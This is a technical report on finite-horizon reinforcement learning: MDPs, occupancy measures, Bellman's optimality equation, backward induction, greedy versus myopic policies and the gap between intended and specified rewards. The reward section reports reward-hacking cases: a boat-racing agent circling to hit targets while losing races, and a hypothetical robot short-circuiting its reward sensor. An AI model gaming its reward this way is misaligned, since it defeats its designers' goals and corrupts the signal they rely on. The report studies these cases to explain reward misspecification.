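# Bellman optimality and greedy policies in finite-horizon reinforcement learning, and what reasoning about optimal agents assumes about the reward

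## Decisions over a fixed number of steps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step, an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model) takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists games, robotics, autonomous driving and health care among the applications, and calls reinforcement learning a cornerstone of fine-tuning for large language models.

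The mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the early 1950s. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, Bellman's optimality equation gives the best achievable total reward by working backwards from the last step. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value does as well as any agent can. Both results are relative to a reward function that somebody has to supply. Nothing in the equation tests whether that function is a good one, so an optimal agent can still fail the person who wrote its reward.

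### States, actions, transitions and rewards

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In its finite-horizon form it has five parts:

- a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states, the situations in which the agent may find itself;
- a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions;
- the horizon $H$, the number of steps in one episode, with the steps numbered $h = 1, \dots, H$;
- transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$;
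- a time-indexed reward $r_h(s,a)$, the number that the agent earns for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.

The owner of a machine that wears out faces a five-step decision problem each working week, choosing every morning whether to run the machine or repair it.

An episode starts in a state $s_1$ drawn from a starting distribution $\rho$. The agent picks $a_1$, receives reward $r_1(s_1,a_1)$, moves to $s_2$ with probability $P_1(s_2 \mid s_1,a_1)$, and continues this way until it has acted $H$ times. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) allows the reward to be random and then averages over it. If the goal is to maximize the expected total reward, we can replace the random reward with its average, the fixed number $r_h(s,a)$, without changing the problem.

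Textbooks differ on whether $h$ counts up or down. In MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), $h$ is the number of steps left, so $h=1$ is the last decision. Chen and colleagues count steps from the start, and all the formulas below follow that convention. Murphy reserves "finite horizon" for tasks whose length is fixed and known, which excludes the many tasks, such as a conversation with a chatbot, that end at a time nobody set beforehand.

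The Markov property is the restriction that gives the model its name. The chances for the next state depend on the current step, state and action, and on nothing earlier:

$$\Pr(s_{h+1}=s' \mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_h,a_h) = P_h(s' \mid s_h,a_h).$$

This loses no generality in principle, as Murphy points out, because one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters. But the larger state can require a great deal of computation. For example, a state that records ten observations, each with ten possible values, has ten billion possible values.

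The same restriction applies to the reward, since $r_h(s,a)$ does not depend on earlier states or actions. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft whose goal is to shear a sheep for wool. It can be hard to tell from a single state, or a single change of state, whether the agent has done this, so either the state must include some history or the reward must depend on it. An MDP also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Problems in which it observes only part of the state (partially observed MDPs) are far harder to solve.

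A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, written $\pi_h(s)$. The policy depends on $h$ because the best action in a given state may change as the end approaches.

### The value of a policy

Since the transitions are random, the same policy can earn different totals in different episodes. The quantity to compare is the average. The value of a policy $\pi$ at step $h$ is

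$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_h(s_h,a_h) + r_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1}) + \dots + r_H(s_H,a_H) \,\big|\, s_h = s \,\big],$$

where $\pi$ chooses every action. In words, it is the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end of the episode if it follows $\pi$. The action value is

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1}) + \dots + r_H(s_H,a_H) \,\big|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a \,\big],$$

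which is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and follows $\pi$ from the next step on.

The only difference is the first action. Averaging the action values with the policy's own probabilities gives back the value:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi_h(a \mid s)\, Q_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The action value is useful because $a$ may be an action that $\pi$ never takes. It gives the value of departing from the policy for a single step, and one finds a better policy by comparing such departures. The optimal value $V_h^{*}(s)$ and optimal action value $Q_h^{*}(s,a)$ are the largest that any policy can reach, and they can be computed with the Bellman optimality equation. A policy's score for the whole episode is its value at the first step averaged over the starting states, $V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}[V_1^{\pi}(s)]$.

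The finite-horizon setting here omits the discount factor, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward $t$ steps away to $\gamma^t$ times its size. Discounting is mainly used to keep infinite sums finite. MIT's notes compare a policy that earns 1 at every step with one that earns 2. The second is better, but if the process never stops, both totals are infinite and we cannot rank the policies by their totals. With $H$ steps, the totals are $H$ and $2H$, so we can. Chen and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ cannot exceed $H-h+1$, the number of steps left.

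Discounting also makes an agent hurry. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting is still possible with a finite horizon, though according to MIT's notes one "usually" sets $\gamma$ to 1. Leaving $\gamma$ out loses no generality, because the reward $r_h$ may differ from step to step, so a designer who wants later rewards to count for less can build the discount into $r_h$.

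### How often a policy does what

There is a second way to write the value of a policy, and it makes the role of the reward much easier to see. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ is the list of probabilities

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a \mid s_1 \sim \rho,\ \pi),$$

with one entry for each step, state and action. An entry gives the share of episodes in which the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. For each step the entries add up to 1.

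To get from occupancy to value, start from the definition. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[r_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Each expectation on the right is an average of $r_h(s,a)$ over the pairs $(s,a)$ that may come up at step $h$, and the weights in that average are exactly the occupancies. Hence

$$V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

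The value of a policy is the sum of occupancy times reward over all steps, states and actions. For rewards that do not change over time, *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) first adds the occupancies over the steps, which leaves one number for each state-action pair. If the reward depends on the step, each step's occupancies must be kept separate.

Not every list of probabilities is the occupancy measure of some policy. The probability of being in a state at one step has to equal the probability that flows into it from the step before:

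$$\sum_{a} d_{h+1}^{\pi}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\, P_h(s' \mid s,a),$$

and at the first step the state probabilities must match $\rho$. Any list that meets these conditions does belong to a policy, and one can read the policy off it. *Efficient Rate Optimal Regret for Adversarial Contextual MDPs Using Online Function Approximation* (2023) makes use of this correspondence. Because $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s$ multiplied by $\pi_h(a \mid s)$, dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers $\pi_h(a \mid s)$. The division fails only for states that the policy never reaches at that step, where its choice makes no difference to the total anyway.

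These conditions do not involve the reward. The transitions and the policy determine how often each state and action occurs, and the reward only assigns a number to each occurrence. The same policy can therefore have quite different values under two different reward functions.

### Intended reward, specified reward and reward signal

So far we have called $r_h$ "the reward", as if there were only one candidate. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that an MDP defines optimal behaviour given a reward function but does not specify where that function comes from. They call an MDP without its reward a world model. Somebody has to add the reward, so we need to distinguish what the designer wants, the reward function the designer writes down, and the reward values the agent receives as it runs.

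The intended reward $r$ is the function that would express what the designer wants. The specified reward, or proxy, $\hat r$ is the function that the agent actually gets. The reward signal is a stream of numbers rather than a function, with one number per step, and when everything works the number at step $h$ equals $\hat r_h(s_h,a_h)$. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) makes the same distinction between function and signal, with the designer implementing a reward function that calculates the signals. A mistake in the implementation, which the paper calls misspecification, is a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer built.

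*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples that show why the signal needs its own name. In a boat-racing game, an agent trained by Amodei and Clark found that it could circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored highly but lost every race. The signal matched the written reward $\hat r$, but $\hat r$ differed from $r$. In the second example, which is hypothetical, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. Here $\hat r$ may have been exactly what the designer wanted, but the signal no longer came from it. The paper calls both cases "reward corruption", which suits its purpose because in both the agent collects high reward for bad behaviour. They need different repairs, though, since better wiring would not have changed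 the boat's behaviour.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides these cases differently, into flawed reward functions and environments with bugs or loopholes that let the agent bypass the challenge, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. In an MDP the boundary mostly disappears, because a bug is a reachable state-action pair that $\hat r$ scores higher than $r$ would.

Notation for the proxy and intended rewards varies between papers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also uses $\hat r$ for the proxy, but writes the intended reward as $r^*$. This report omits the asterisk from the intended reward because it already marks optimal values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put a tilde on the proxy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses plain $R$ for the training reward and $R^*$ for the intended reward, which the agent does not observe.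 Everitt and colleagues' notation is the most likely to cause confusion, because their hat marks the reward that the agent observes, after any corruption.

A reward function $r$ that captures what the designer wants may not exist. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows the designer to observe more than the agent does, so what the designer cares about need not be a function of the agent's states and actions. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) points out that people choose a reward function partly based on their beliefs about the agent, which can be wrong. In one example, a user is confused about what some buttons do, and no reward function would both produce the outcome the user wants and seem to the user correct for the task. $r$ is therefore an idealisation, but a useful one, because we cannot say that $\hat r$ has gone wrong without some standard of what the designer wanted.

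With both functions in hand, every policy has two values. Let $V$ stand for value under $r$ and $\hat V$ for value under $\hat r$. The occupancy measure is the same in both, so the difference is

$$\hat V_1^{\pi}(\rho) - V_1^{\pi}(\rho) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big(\hat r_h(s,a) - r_h(s,a)\big).$$

An error in the specified reward affects a policy's expected return in proportion to how often the policy encounters it. A large error in states the policy never visits has no effect unless a changed policy starts visiting them.

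### Planning and learning

Planning means computing a good policy when the model, meaning the transition probabilities and the reward function, is known. It needs no data. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, dynamic programming solves the problem exactly. Murphy notes that the model is typically unknown, in which case the agent has to learn by estimating what it needs from experience.

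The experience can come from a simulator that the agent can query, from the agent's own trial and error, or from a fixed record of past behaviour. Model-based methods use it to estimate the transitions and rewards, then plan as if the estimates were exact. Model-free methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, learn the values or the policy directly. Chen and colleagues devote most of their book to how much data each approach needs. Even in that analysis, they assume that the learner knows the reward function from the start, though they remark that the assumption is not essential. It is statistically mild because, if the reward is deterministic, a single visit reveals $\hat r_h(s,a)$, while estimating a transition probability accurately takes many visits.

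However, the reward that the learner knows or estimates is $\hat r$. More experience improves its estimates of the transitions and the specified reward, but the data do not contain the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, they consider a mirror image in which a state with true reward $x$ has true reward $1-x$ instead. If every distortion between true and observed reward is possible, some distortion makes the observed rewards in the mirror world identical to those in the original. An agent would then see the same histories in both worlds, and any gain in true reward in one would be matched by an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since they allowed every distortion. All their positive results assume some link between the two rewards, namely a limit on how many states can be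 corrupt, possibly along with a set of states where the designers have ensured that the observed reward is the true one.

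## The Bellman optimality equation and backward induction

A direct way to find the best policy is to compute the value of every policy and keep the one with the largest value. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called this the classical approach and judged it impractical, because even a moderate number of steps and choices produces too many policies to compare. Enumeration is harder still when outcomes are random, because a plan must then specify an action for every state the agent might reach, rather than a single list of actions. Bellman considered enumeration "virtually impossible" in that case.

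In his alternative, the agent needs only a rule that gives the right action for the current day and state. The owner of the machine does not need to decide on Monday what to do on Thursday, and can apply the rule again when Thursday comes. The Bellman optimality equation produces such a rule one step at a time, working backward from the last step.

### The principle of optimality

According to Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman first took an interest in multistage decision problems in the summer of 1949. He published a note on the theory in 1952. His 1954 paper, which began as an address to the American Mathematical Society, contains the principle of optimality, the idea behind the equation. Under this principle, whatever an optimal policy's initial state and first decisions are, its remaining decisions "must constitute an optimal policy" for the state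 that results from the first decisions.

Bellman described the principle as intuitive and did not prove it there. To see the intuition, suppose a policy earns as much as possible over the whole week but could earn more from Thursday on. The owner could leave Monday to Wednesday unchanged and use a better plan from Thursday. That would improve the week as a whole, so the original policy was not the best. This reasoning is sound for an MDP, but it assumes that a better end to the week always makes for a better week, which is not true for some goals.

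In the 1954 paper, the score depends only on the state in which the process ends. Let $f_N(i)$ be the best expected score from state $i$ with $N$ decisions left, and let $a_{ij}(q)$ be the probability that decision $q$ moves the process from state $i$ to state $j$. With finitely many states, the principle gives

$$f_N(i) = \max_q \sum_j a_{ij}(q)\, f_{N-1}(j).$$

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, added a reward $b_i(q)$ for each decision:

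$$f_N(i) = \max_q \Big[\, b_i(q) + \sum_j a_{ij}(q)\, f_{N-1}(j) \Big].$$

Apart from its notation, this is the modern optimality equation. Bellman counted the decisions left rather than the steps taken, and his rewards and transition probabilities were the same at every step.

### Deriving the equation

After step $H$ there is nothing left to earn, so $V^*_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state $s$. Now suppose that we already know $V^*_{h+1}(s')$, the most that an agent can expect from each state $s'$ at the next step. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, it earns $r_h(s,a)$ at once and lands in $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. From there it can expect at most $V^*_{h+1}(s')$. Averaging over the possible next states gives

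$$Q^*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{h+1}(s').$$

The agent is free to choose $a$, so the best it can do is

$$V^*_h(s) = \max_a Q^*_h(s,a).$$

Chen and colleagues give the optimality equations in this form. These equations differ from those for the value of a fixed policy only in taking the largest action value instead of the average.

The maximum at the next step is inside the average over next states because the agent sees which state it has reached before choosing again. In *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) illustrate this with an unemployed worker who has two periods left. In each period she receives a wage offer and either accepts it permanently or takes unemployment benefit. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the second offer will be either 4 or 20, with equal probability. She will take 20 if it is offered and the benefit otherwise, so the second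 period is worth 15 on average. If she had to decide before seeing the offer, it would be worth only 12. Without discounting, turning down the first offer is therefore worth $10 + 15 = 25$, so she should accept it only if it pays at least 12.5 per period.

### Why no policy can do better

The derivation assumed that $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ is the most reward an agent can expect from $s'$ onward, however it got there. A proof by induction shows that this holds even for agents that remember their past or choose actions at random. Until that proof is complete, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ denote only the numbers that the two equations produce.

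Write $\eta_h = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},a_{h-1},s_h)$ for the history up to step $h$. Let $\pi$ be any policy at all. It may choose action $a$ with a probability $\pi_h(a \mid \eta_h)$ that depends on the entire history. Let $V^\pi_h(\eta_h)$ be the total reward that it can expect from step $h$ to the end, with $V^\pi_{H+1} = 0$. Then

$$V^\pi_h(\eta_h) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid \eta_h)\Big[\, r_h(s_h,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s_h,a)\, V^\pi_{h+1}(\eta_h,a,s') \Big].$$

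The claim is that $V^\pi_h(\eta_h) \le V^*_h(s_h)$ for every step and every history.

At step $H+1$ both sides are 0, so the claim is true there. Suppose that it is true at step $h+1$. Then replacing $V^\pi_{h+1}(\eta_h,a,s')$ with $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ cannot lower the right-hand side, because probabilities are never negative. After the replacement, the expression in brackets is exactly $Q^*_h(s_h,a)$. Hence

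$$V^\pi_h(\eta_h) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid \eta_h)\, Q^*_h(s_h,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q^*_h(s_h,a) \;=\; V^*_h(s_h).$$

The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The claim therefore holds at step $h$, and by induction at every earlier step.

Some policy reaches this limit. Let $\pi^*_h(s)$ be any action that maximizes $Q^*_h(s,a)$, which exists because there are finitely many actions. This policy is deterministic and depends only on the step and the current state. Suppose its value from step $h+1$ on is $V^*_{h+1}$. Then the first inequality in the proof becomes an equality because the replacement changes nothing, and the second does too because the policy puts all its probability on a maximizing action. By the same induction, $V^{\pi^*}_h(s) = V^*_h(s)$ at every step and state.

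So $V^*$ is the optimal value, and neither memory nor randomness can improve on it. A single policy is best from every state at every step, so we can find it without knowing where an episode will start. If two actions tie for the highest value, the agent may take either or choose between them at random. Many policies can therefore be optimal, but they all share one value function, and Bellman pointed out that we can recover every optimal policy from it.

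The proof also establishes the principle of optimality. If a policy is optimal from $s_1$, the rest of it must be optimal after every history that it reaches with positive probability, because falling short of $V^*$ there would make it fall short of $V^*_1(s_1)$ too. An optimal policy may do anything in states that it reaches with probability zero, but the two equations give a best action even there.

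### Backward induction and its cost

Backward induction is the procedure of solving these equations from the last step to the first:

1. Set $V^*_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state.
2. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, compute $Q^*_h(s,a)$ for every state and action, set $V^*_h(s)$ to the largest of them, and record an action that attains it.

When the algorithm reaches step 1, the recorded actions form an optimal policy. The values are exact if the rewards and transition probabilities are exact, but errors in estimated values carry back to earlier steps.

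Let $S$ be the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Averaging over the next state takes about $S$ multiplications for each state-action pair. There are $SA$ pairs and $H$ steps, so backward induction takes on the order of $H S^2 A$ operations. Finding the maxima adds only about $HSA$ comparisons. If most transitions have probability zero, as they do for a robot that can move only to neighbouring squares, we can skip them and do fewer operations.

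Enumerating every policy takes far more computation than backward induction. A deterministic policy that depends only on step and state picks one of $A$ actions in each of $SH$ situations, so there are $A^{SH}$ such policies. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, there are $10^{5000}$ policies, while backward induction takes about five million multiplications. Doubling the horizon doubles the work for backward induction but squares the number of policies.

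The remaining difficulty is the number of states, because backward induction must compute a value for each one. Sargent and Stachurski give the example of a bookseller who stocks up to 10 copies of each of 100 titles. There are $11^{100}$ possible inventories, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

### The machine that wears out

Suppose three days of the owner's working week remain, so $H = 3$, with Wednesday as step 1 and Friday as step 3. Each morning the machine is either Good or Worn. Running it for the day earns 4 if it is Good and 1 if it is Worn. Repairing it earns −1 and leaves it Good the next morning. A Good machine that runs is equally likely to be Good or Worn the next day, and a Worn machine that runs stays Worn. These earnings are the intended reward $r$, which is the same every day.

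On Friday, only the immediate reward matters. Running gives a higher reward than repairing in both states, so the values of Good and Worn are 4 and 1.

On Thursday, running a Good machine earns 4 and leaves an even chance of each state on Friday:

$$Q^*_2(\text{Good},\text{run}) = 4 + \tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(1) = 6.5.$$

If the machine is not Worn, repairing it would yield only $-1 + 4 = 3$, less than the 6.5 from running it. If it is Worn, running it yields $1 + 1 = 2$ and repairing it yields $-1 + 4 = 3$, so the owner should repair it. The values on Thursday are therefore 6.5 if the machine is not Worn and 3 if it is.

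Wednesday's calculation uses Thursday's values in the same way. Running a Good machine is worth $4 + \tfrac12(6.5) + \tfrac12(3) = 8.75$. Running a Worn machine is worth $1 + 3 = 4$, and repairing it is worth $-1 + 6.5 = 5.5$.

| Step | Good: run | Good: repair | Worn: run | Worn: repair | $V^*_h$(Good) | $V^*_h$(Worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Friday) | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 (Thursday) | 6.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
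| 1 (Wednesday) | 8.75 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 8.75 | 5.5 |

The owner should always run a Good machine. If it is Worn, the best actions are repair on Wednesday, repair on Thursday and run on Friday. Repairing a Worn machine lowers that day's reward by 2, since the owner gives up 1 and pays 1. In return, the machine is Good the next morning instead of Worn. Repair is worthwhile whenever the next day's value of Good exceeds that of Worn by more than 2. This difference is 3.5 after Wednesday, 3 after Thursday and zero after Friday.

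Occupancy measures provide a check on the 8.75. If the machine is Good on Wednesday and the owner follows this policy, it is Good on Thursday with probability 1/2. By Friday the probability is 3/4, because a machine that was Worn on Thursday has had its repair. Multiplying occupancies by rewards and adding them up gives

$$4 + \big(\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1)\big) + \big(\tfrac34 \cdot 4 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1\big) = 4 + 1.5 + 3.25 = 8.75.$$

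Even this small problem has $2^6 = 64$ deterministic policies that depend only on the day and the state. If the owner's choice may also depend on everything that has happened since Wednesday morning, a policy must cover 42 histories, some of which can never occur, so there are $2^{42}$ policies, or more than four trillion. According to the proof, none of these policies earns more than 8.75 from Good or 5.5 from Worn.

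Planning for the full five-day week takes two more rounds. The values of Good and Worn are 11.125 and 7.75 on Tuesday, and 13.4375 and 10.125 on Monday. The best actions on both days are the same as on Wednesday.

An optimal policy sometimes reduces to a formula that we can apply without computing any values. Bellman's 1954 paper describes two gold mines and one digging machine. At each stage, the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or breaks down permanently, with probabilities that depend on the mine. The best choice is always the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman notes that this rule does not generally extend to more complicated problems, citing a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro.

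### When there is no last step

Backward induction has nowhere to start if the process never ends. Suppose that an agent discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma < 1$, and that rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time. The future then looks the same from a given state at every step, so the optimal value depends on the state alone:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

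Now the same unknown function appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for all its values at once. In the finite-horizon equation, the values on the right belong to the next step, and we have already computed them.

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the operation on the right-hand side, which turns any list of values $V$ into a new list $\mathcal{T}V$. The equation requires $V^* = \mathcal{T}V^*$, which makes $V^*$ a fixed point of $\mathcal{T}$. Measure the distance between two lists $V$ and $W$ by their largest difference at any state, written $\|V - W\|$. For a given state and action, the reward is the same for both lists, so the expressions in brackets differ by $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $V$ and $W$. That is at most $\gamma\|V-W\|$. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, so

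$$\|\mathcal{T}V - \mathcal{T}W\| \le \gamma\, \|V - W\|.$$

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads there from any starting point. There cannot be two, because applying $\mathcal{T}$ would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they were. If we start from any guess $V_0$ and apply $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly, the error after $k$ rounds is at most $\gamma^k \|V_0 - V^*\|$. This method is value iteration. Chen and colleagues, who work with action values, show that an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes no more than

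$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{\|Q_0 - Q^*\|}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds. The number of states does not appear in this formula, although it does affect the cost of each round.

For the machine with $\gamma = 0.9$, the fixed point is about 24.48 for Good and 21.03 for Worn. The best policy is always to run a Good machine and repair a Worn one. Starting from zero, 75 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01.

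Value iteration from $V_0 = 0$ is the same calculation as backward induction with a discount factor added. After $k$ rounds it gives the exact optimal values of a problem that lasts $k$ steps. These values also approximate the optimal values of the infinite-horizon problem, and the discount factor determines how quickly the approximation improves as $k$ grows.

If $\gamma = 1$, this guarantee fails and the values may grow without limit. For this case, Bellman proved in a 1957 paper that the optimal value stays within a fixed distance of a straight line as the number of steps grows, provided that every decision gives at least some fixed positive probability of moving from any state to any other. The machine does not meet this condition, since a repair never leads to Worn, but its values above follow the same pattern. Successive days add 2.5, 2.25, 2.375 and 2.3125 to the value of Good. These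 increases converge to 7/3, the average daily reward from repairing the machine whenever it is Worn.

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) gives machine-checked proofs for the finite and infinite horizons, using Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if it can verify every step. For the finite horizon, it proves that applying the optimality operation to the best values for $n$ steps gives the best values for $n+1$. "Best" here means best among sequences of deterministic rules, one per step, so the theorem is narrower than the induction above, which also covers random and history-dependent policies. For the infinite horizon, it proves that value iteration converges to the best policy among those that use the same rule at every step.

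Vajjha and colleagues did this work because reinforcement learning is used where mistakes are dangerous. Earlier work on formally safe reinforcement learning typically proved that an agent would respect a safety constraint, but not that its learning algorithm would converge. Their theorems apply to any reward function. In their example, a turtle on a grid earns −10 for visiting a red square, and every proof would still pass the checker if the reward were 10.

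### What the recursion requires

The proof relies on the total reward being a sum, on the Markov property, and on comparing policies by their expected total reward. The sum lets the agent ignore what it has already earned, and the Markov property ensures that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. These two assumptions are easier to relax than the third, because we can often restore the recursion by enlarging the state.

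Bellman's 1957 paper describes a more realistic machine with several possible sources of failure. The chance that one of them causes a breakdown depends on how many items the machine has produced since that source's last inspection. Bellman therefore defined the state as the full list of these counts.

The same remedy works if the reward is not a sum. Suppose the owner cares only whether the week's earnings reach a target. Then the best action on Friday may depend on how much the machine has earned since Monday. Adding the running total to the state solves the problem. The score is then a function of the final state, which is the form Bellman used in 1954.

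Replacing the expectation can cause more serious problems. For example, an agent might want a high total reward but dislike uncertainty, so that its score is the mean of the total minus its variance. Its first action earns nothing and leads to state A or B with equal probability. In B it receives 6, and in A it can choose between 10 and 6.

Backward induction starts in A, where neither option has any variance, so the agent chooses 10. Its total is then 10 or 6, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 4, for a score of 4. But if it plans from the outset to take 6 in A, its total is always 6, so the variance is zero and the score is 6. The best policy therefore includes a decision that looks wrong from A, which violates the principle of optimality. An agent that reconsiders on reaching A has time-inconsistent preferences.

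The proof fails at the step that replaces later values with larger ones. This replacement never lowers an expected total, but it can lower an objective that penalizes variance, because a better result in A increases the spread between A and B. Adding even the agent's full history to the state does not help, because the effect of its choice in A on the variance still depends on what it would have received in B.

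Not all attitudes to risk have this problem. Sargent and Stachurski note that their worker's solution assumes she cares about expected values, and later in the book they extend dynamic programming to other preferences, including risk-sensitive ones. A standard version scores a random total $R$ by $-\tfrac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta R}]$, where a larger $\theta > 0$ means a stronger aversion to risk. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the reward at the current step separates from the rest, and the optimality equation becomes

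$$V^*_h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r_h(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{\theta} \log \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\theta V^*_{h+1}(s')} \Big].$$

The right-hand side still rises whenever a later value rises, so the swap argument behind the principle of optimality still holds. In the example with states A and B, this agent would plan to take 10 in A and would still do so on reaching A.

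## Reading the greedy policy off the value function

Backward induction records a best action whenever it takes a maximum, but it need not. Anyone who keeps the table of optimal action values can recover the policy later by picking an action with the largest value at each step and state:

$$\pi^*_h(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^*_h(s,a).$$

The symbol $\arg\max_a$ denotes the set of actions that attain the maximum. A policy that always chooses from this set is greedy with respect to $Q^*$, and the earlier proof by induction shows that it is optimal.

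To choose a greedy action, an agent that has only the state values $V^*$ must first compute $Q^*_h$ from the Bellman equation, which requires the reward function and the transition probabilities. For example, suppose the owner finds the machine Worn on Wednesday and has kept only the state values. Those values don't give the value of each action, so the owner has to redo Wednesday's calculation using what each action earns and where it leads.

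The table of $Q^*$ has $HSA$ entries instead of $HS$, but choosing an action from it only requires comparing $A$ numbers. Q-learning estimates action values because the agent can act on them without building a model. Chen and colleagues point out that avoiding a model can save a lot of memory, though standard versions of Q-learning need more data than the best methods in some regimes. An agent with a model can also reuse it for a new task without collecting new data. But $Q^*$ adds the reward and the later consequences together, so a change of reward generally means learning the table again.

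Actions that tie for the largest value have equal expected totals, but their consequences may still differ. If a repair cost 2 instead of 1, running and repairing a Worn machine on Thursday would both be worth 2. Repairing would leave the machine Good on Friday, while running would leave it Worn. An owner might care about that difference for a reason the reward omits, but the greedy policy would not take it into account.

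### Greedy and short-sighted policies

A greedy policy compares only the actions available now, but it compares them by $Q^*_h(s,a)$, which includes all the reward the agent can expect afterwards. In much of computer science, by contrast, a greedy algorithm takes whatever looks best immediately and ignores what comes later. In an MDP, the policy that does this maximizes $r_h(s,a)$ at each step and is usually called myopic.

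The myopic owner always runs the machine, because running earns more than repairing on any given day. Starting from Worn on Wednesday, he earns $1+1+1 = 3$, while an owner following the greedy policy earns 5.5 on average. Starting from Good, the myopic owner averages 8.25 and the greedy owner 8.75. The difference grows with the horizon. Over a five-day week that starts with a Worn machine, the myopic owner earns 5 and the greedy owner averages 10.125.

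Myopic choice is optimal at the last step and whenever the agent's action has no effect on the next state. In both cases, expected future reward is the same for every action, so only immediate reward determines which action is best. An example of the second case is a shop that sets a price each day for new customers who don't know the earlier prices.

One step of maximization is enough because $Q^*_h(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterward, which the agent will do if it maximizes again at each later step. If somebody else will take over the machine on Thursday and run it badly, the agent should choose Wednesday's action using the action values of the policy that will actually follow, rather than $Q^*$.

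### The performance difference lemma

We can use the performance difference lemma to work out how much an agent loses if it sometimes takes the wrong action. We don't have to trace every consequence, even though a single mistake may lead to a bad state, from which further mistakes lead to worse ones.

Taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards loses $V^*_h(s) - Q^*_h(s,a)$, which is never negative and is zero for an optimal action. Writing out $Q^*$, the loss at step $h$ is

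$$V^*_h(s_h) - r_h(s_h,a_h) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h,a_h\big].$$

Now let the agent follow some policy $\pi$, add these losses over the whole episode and take the average. The value $V^*_2(s_2)$ enters with a minus sign at step 1 and with a plus sign at step 2, so it cancels, and so does every later value up to $V^*_H$. Since $V^*_{H+1} = 0$, only $V^*_1(s_1)$ and the rewards remain. The expected total of the rewards is $V^\pi_1(s_1)$, so

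$$V^*_1(s_1) - V^\pi_1(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big( V^*_h(s_h) - Q^*_h(s_h,a_h) \big) \Big].$$

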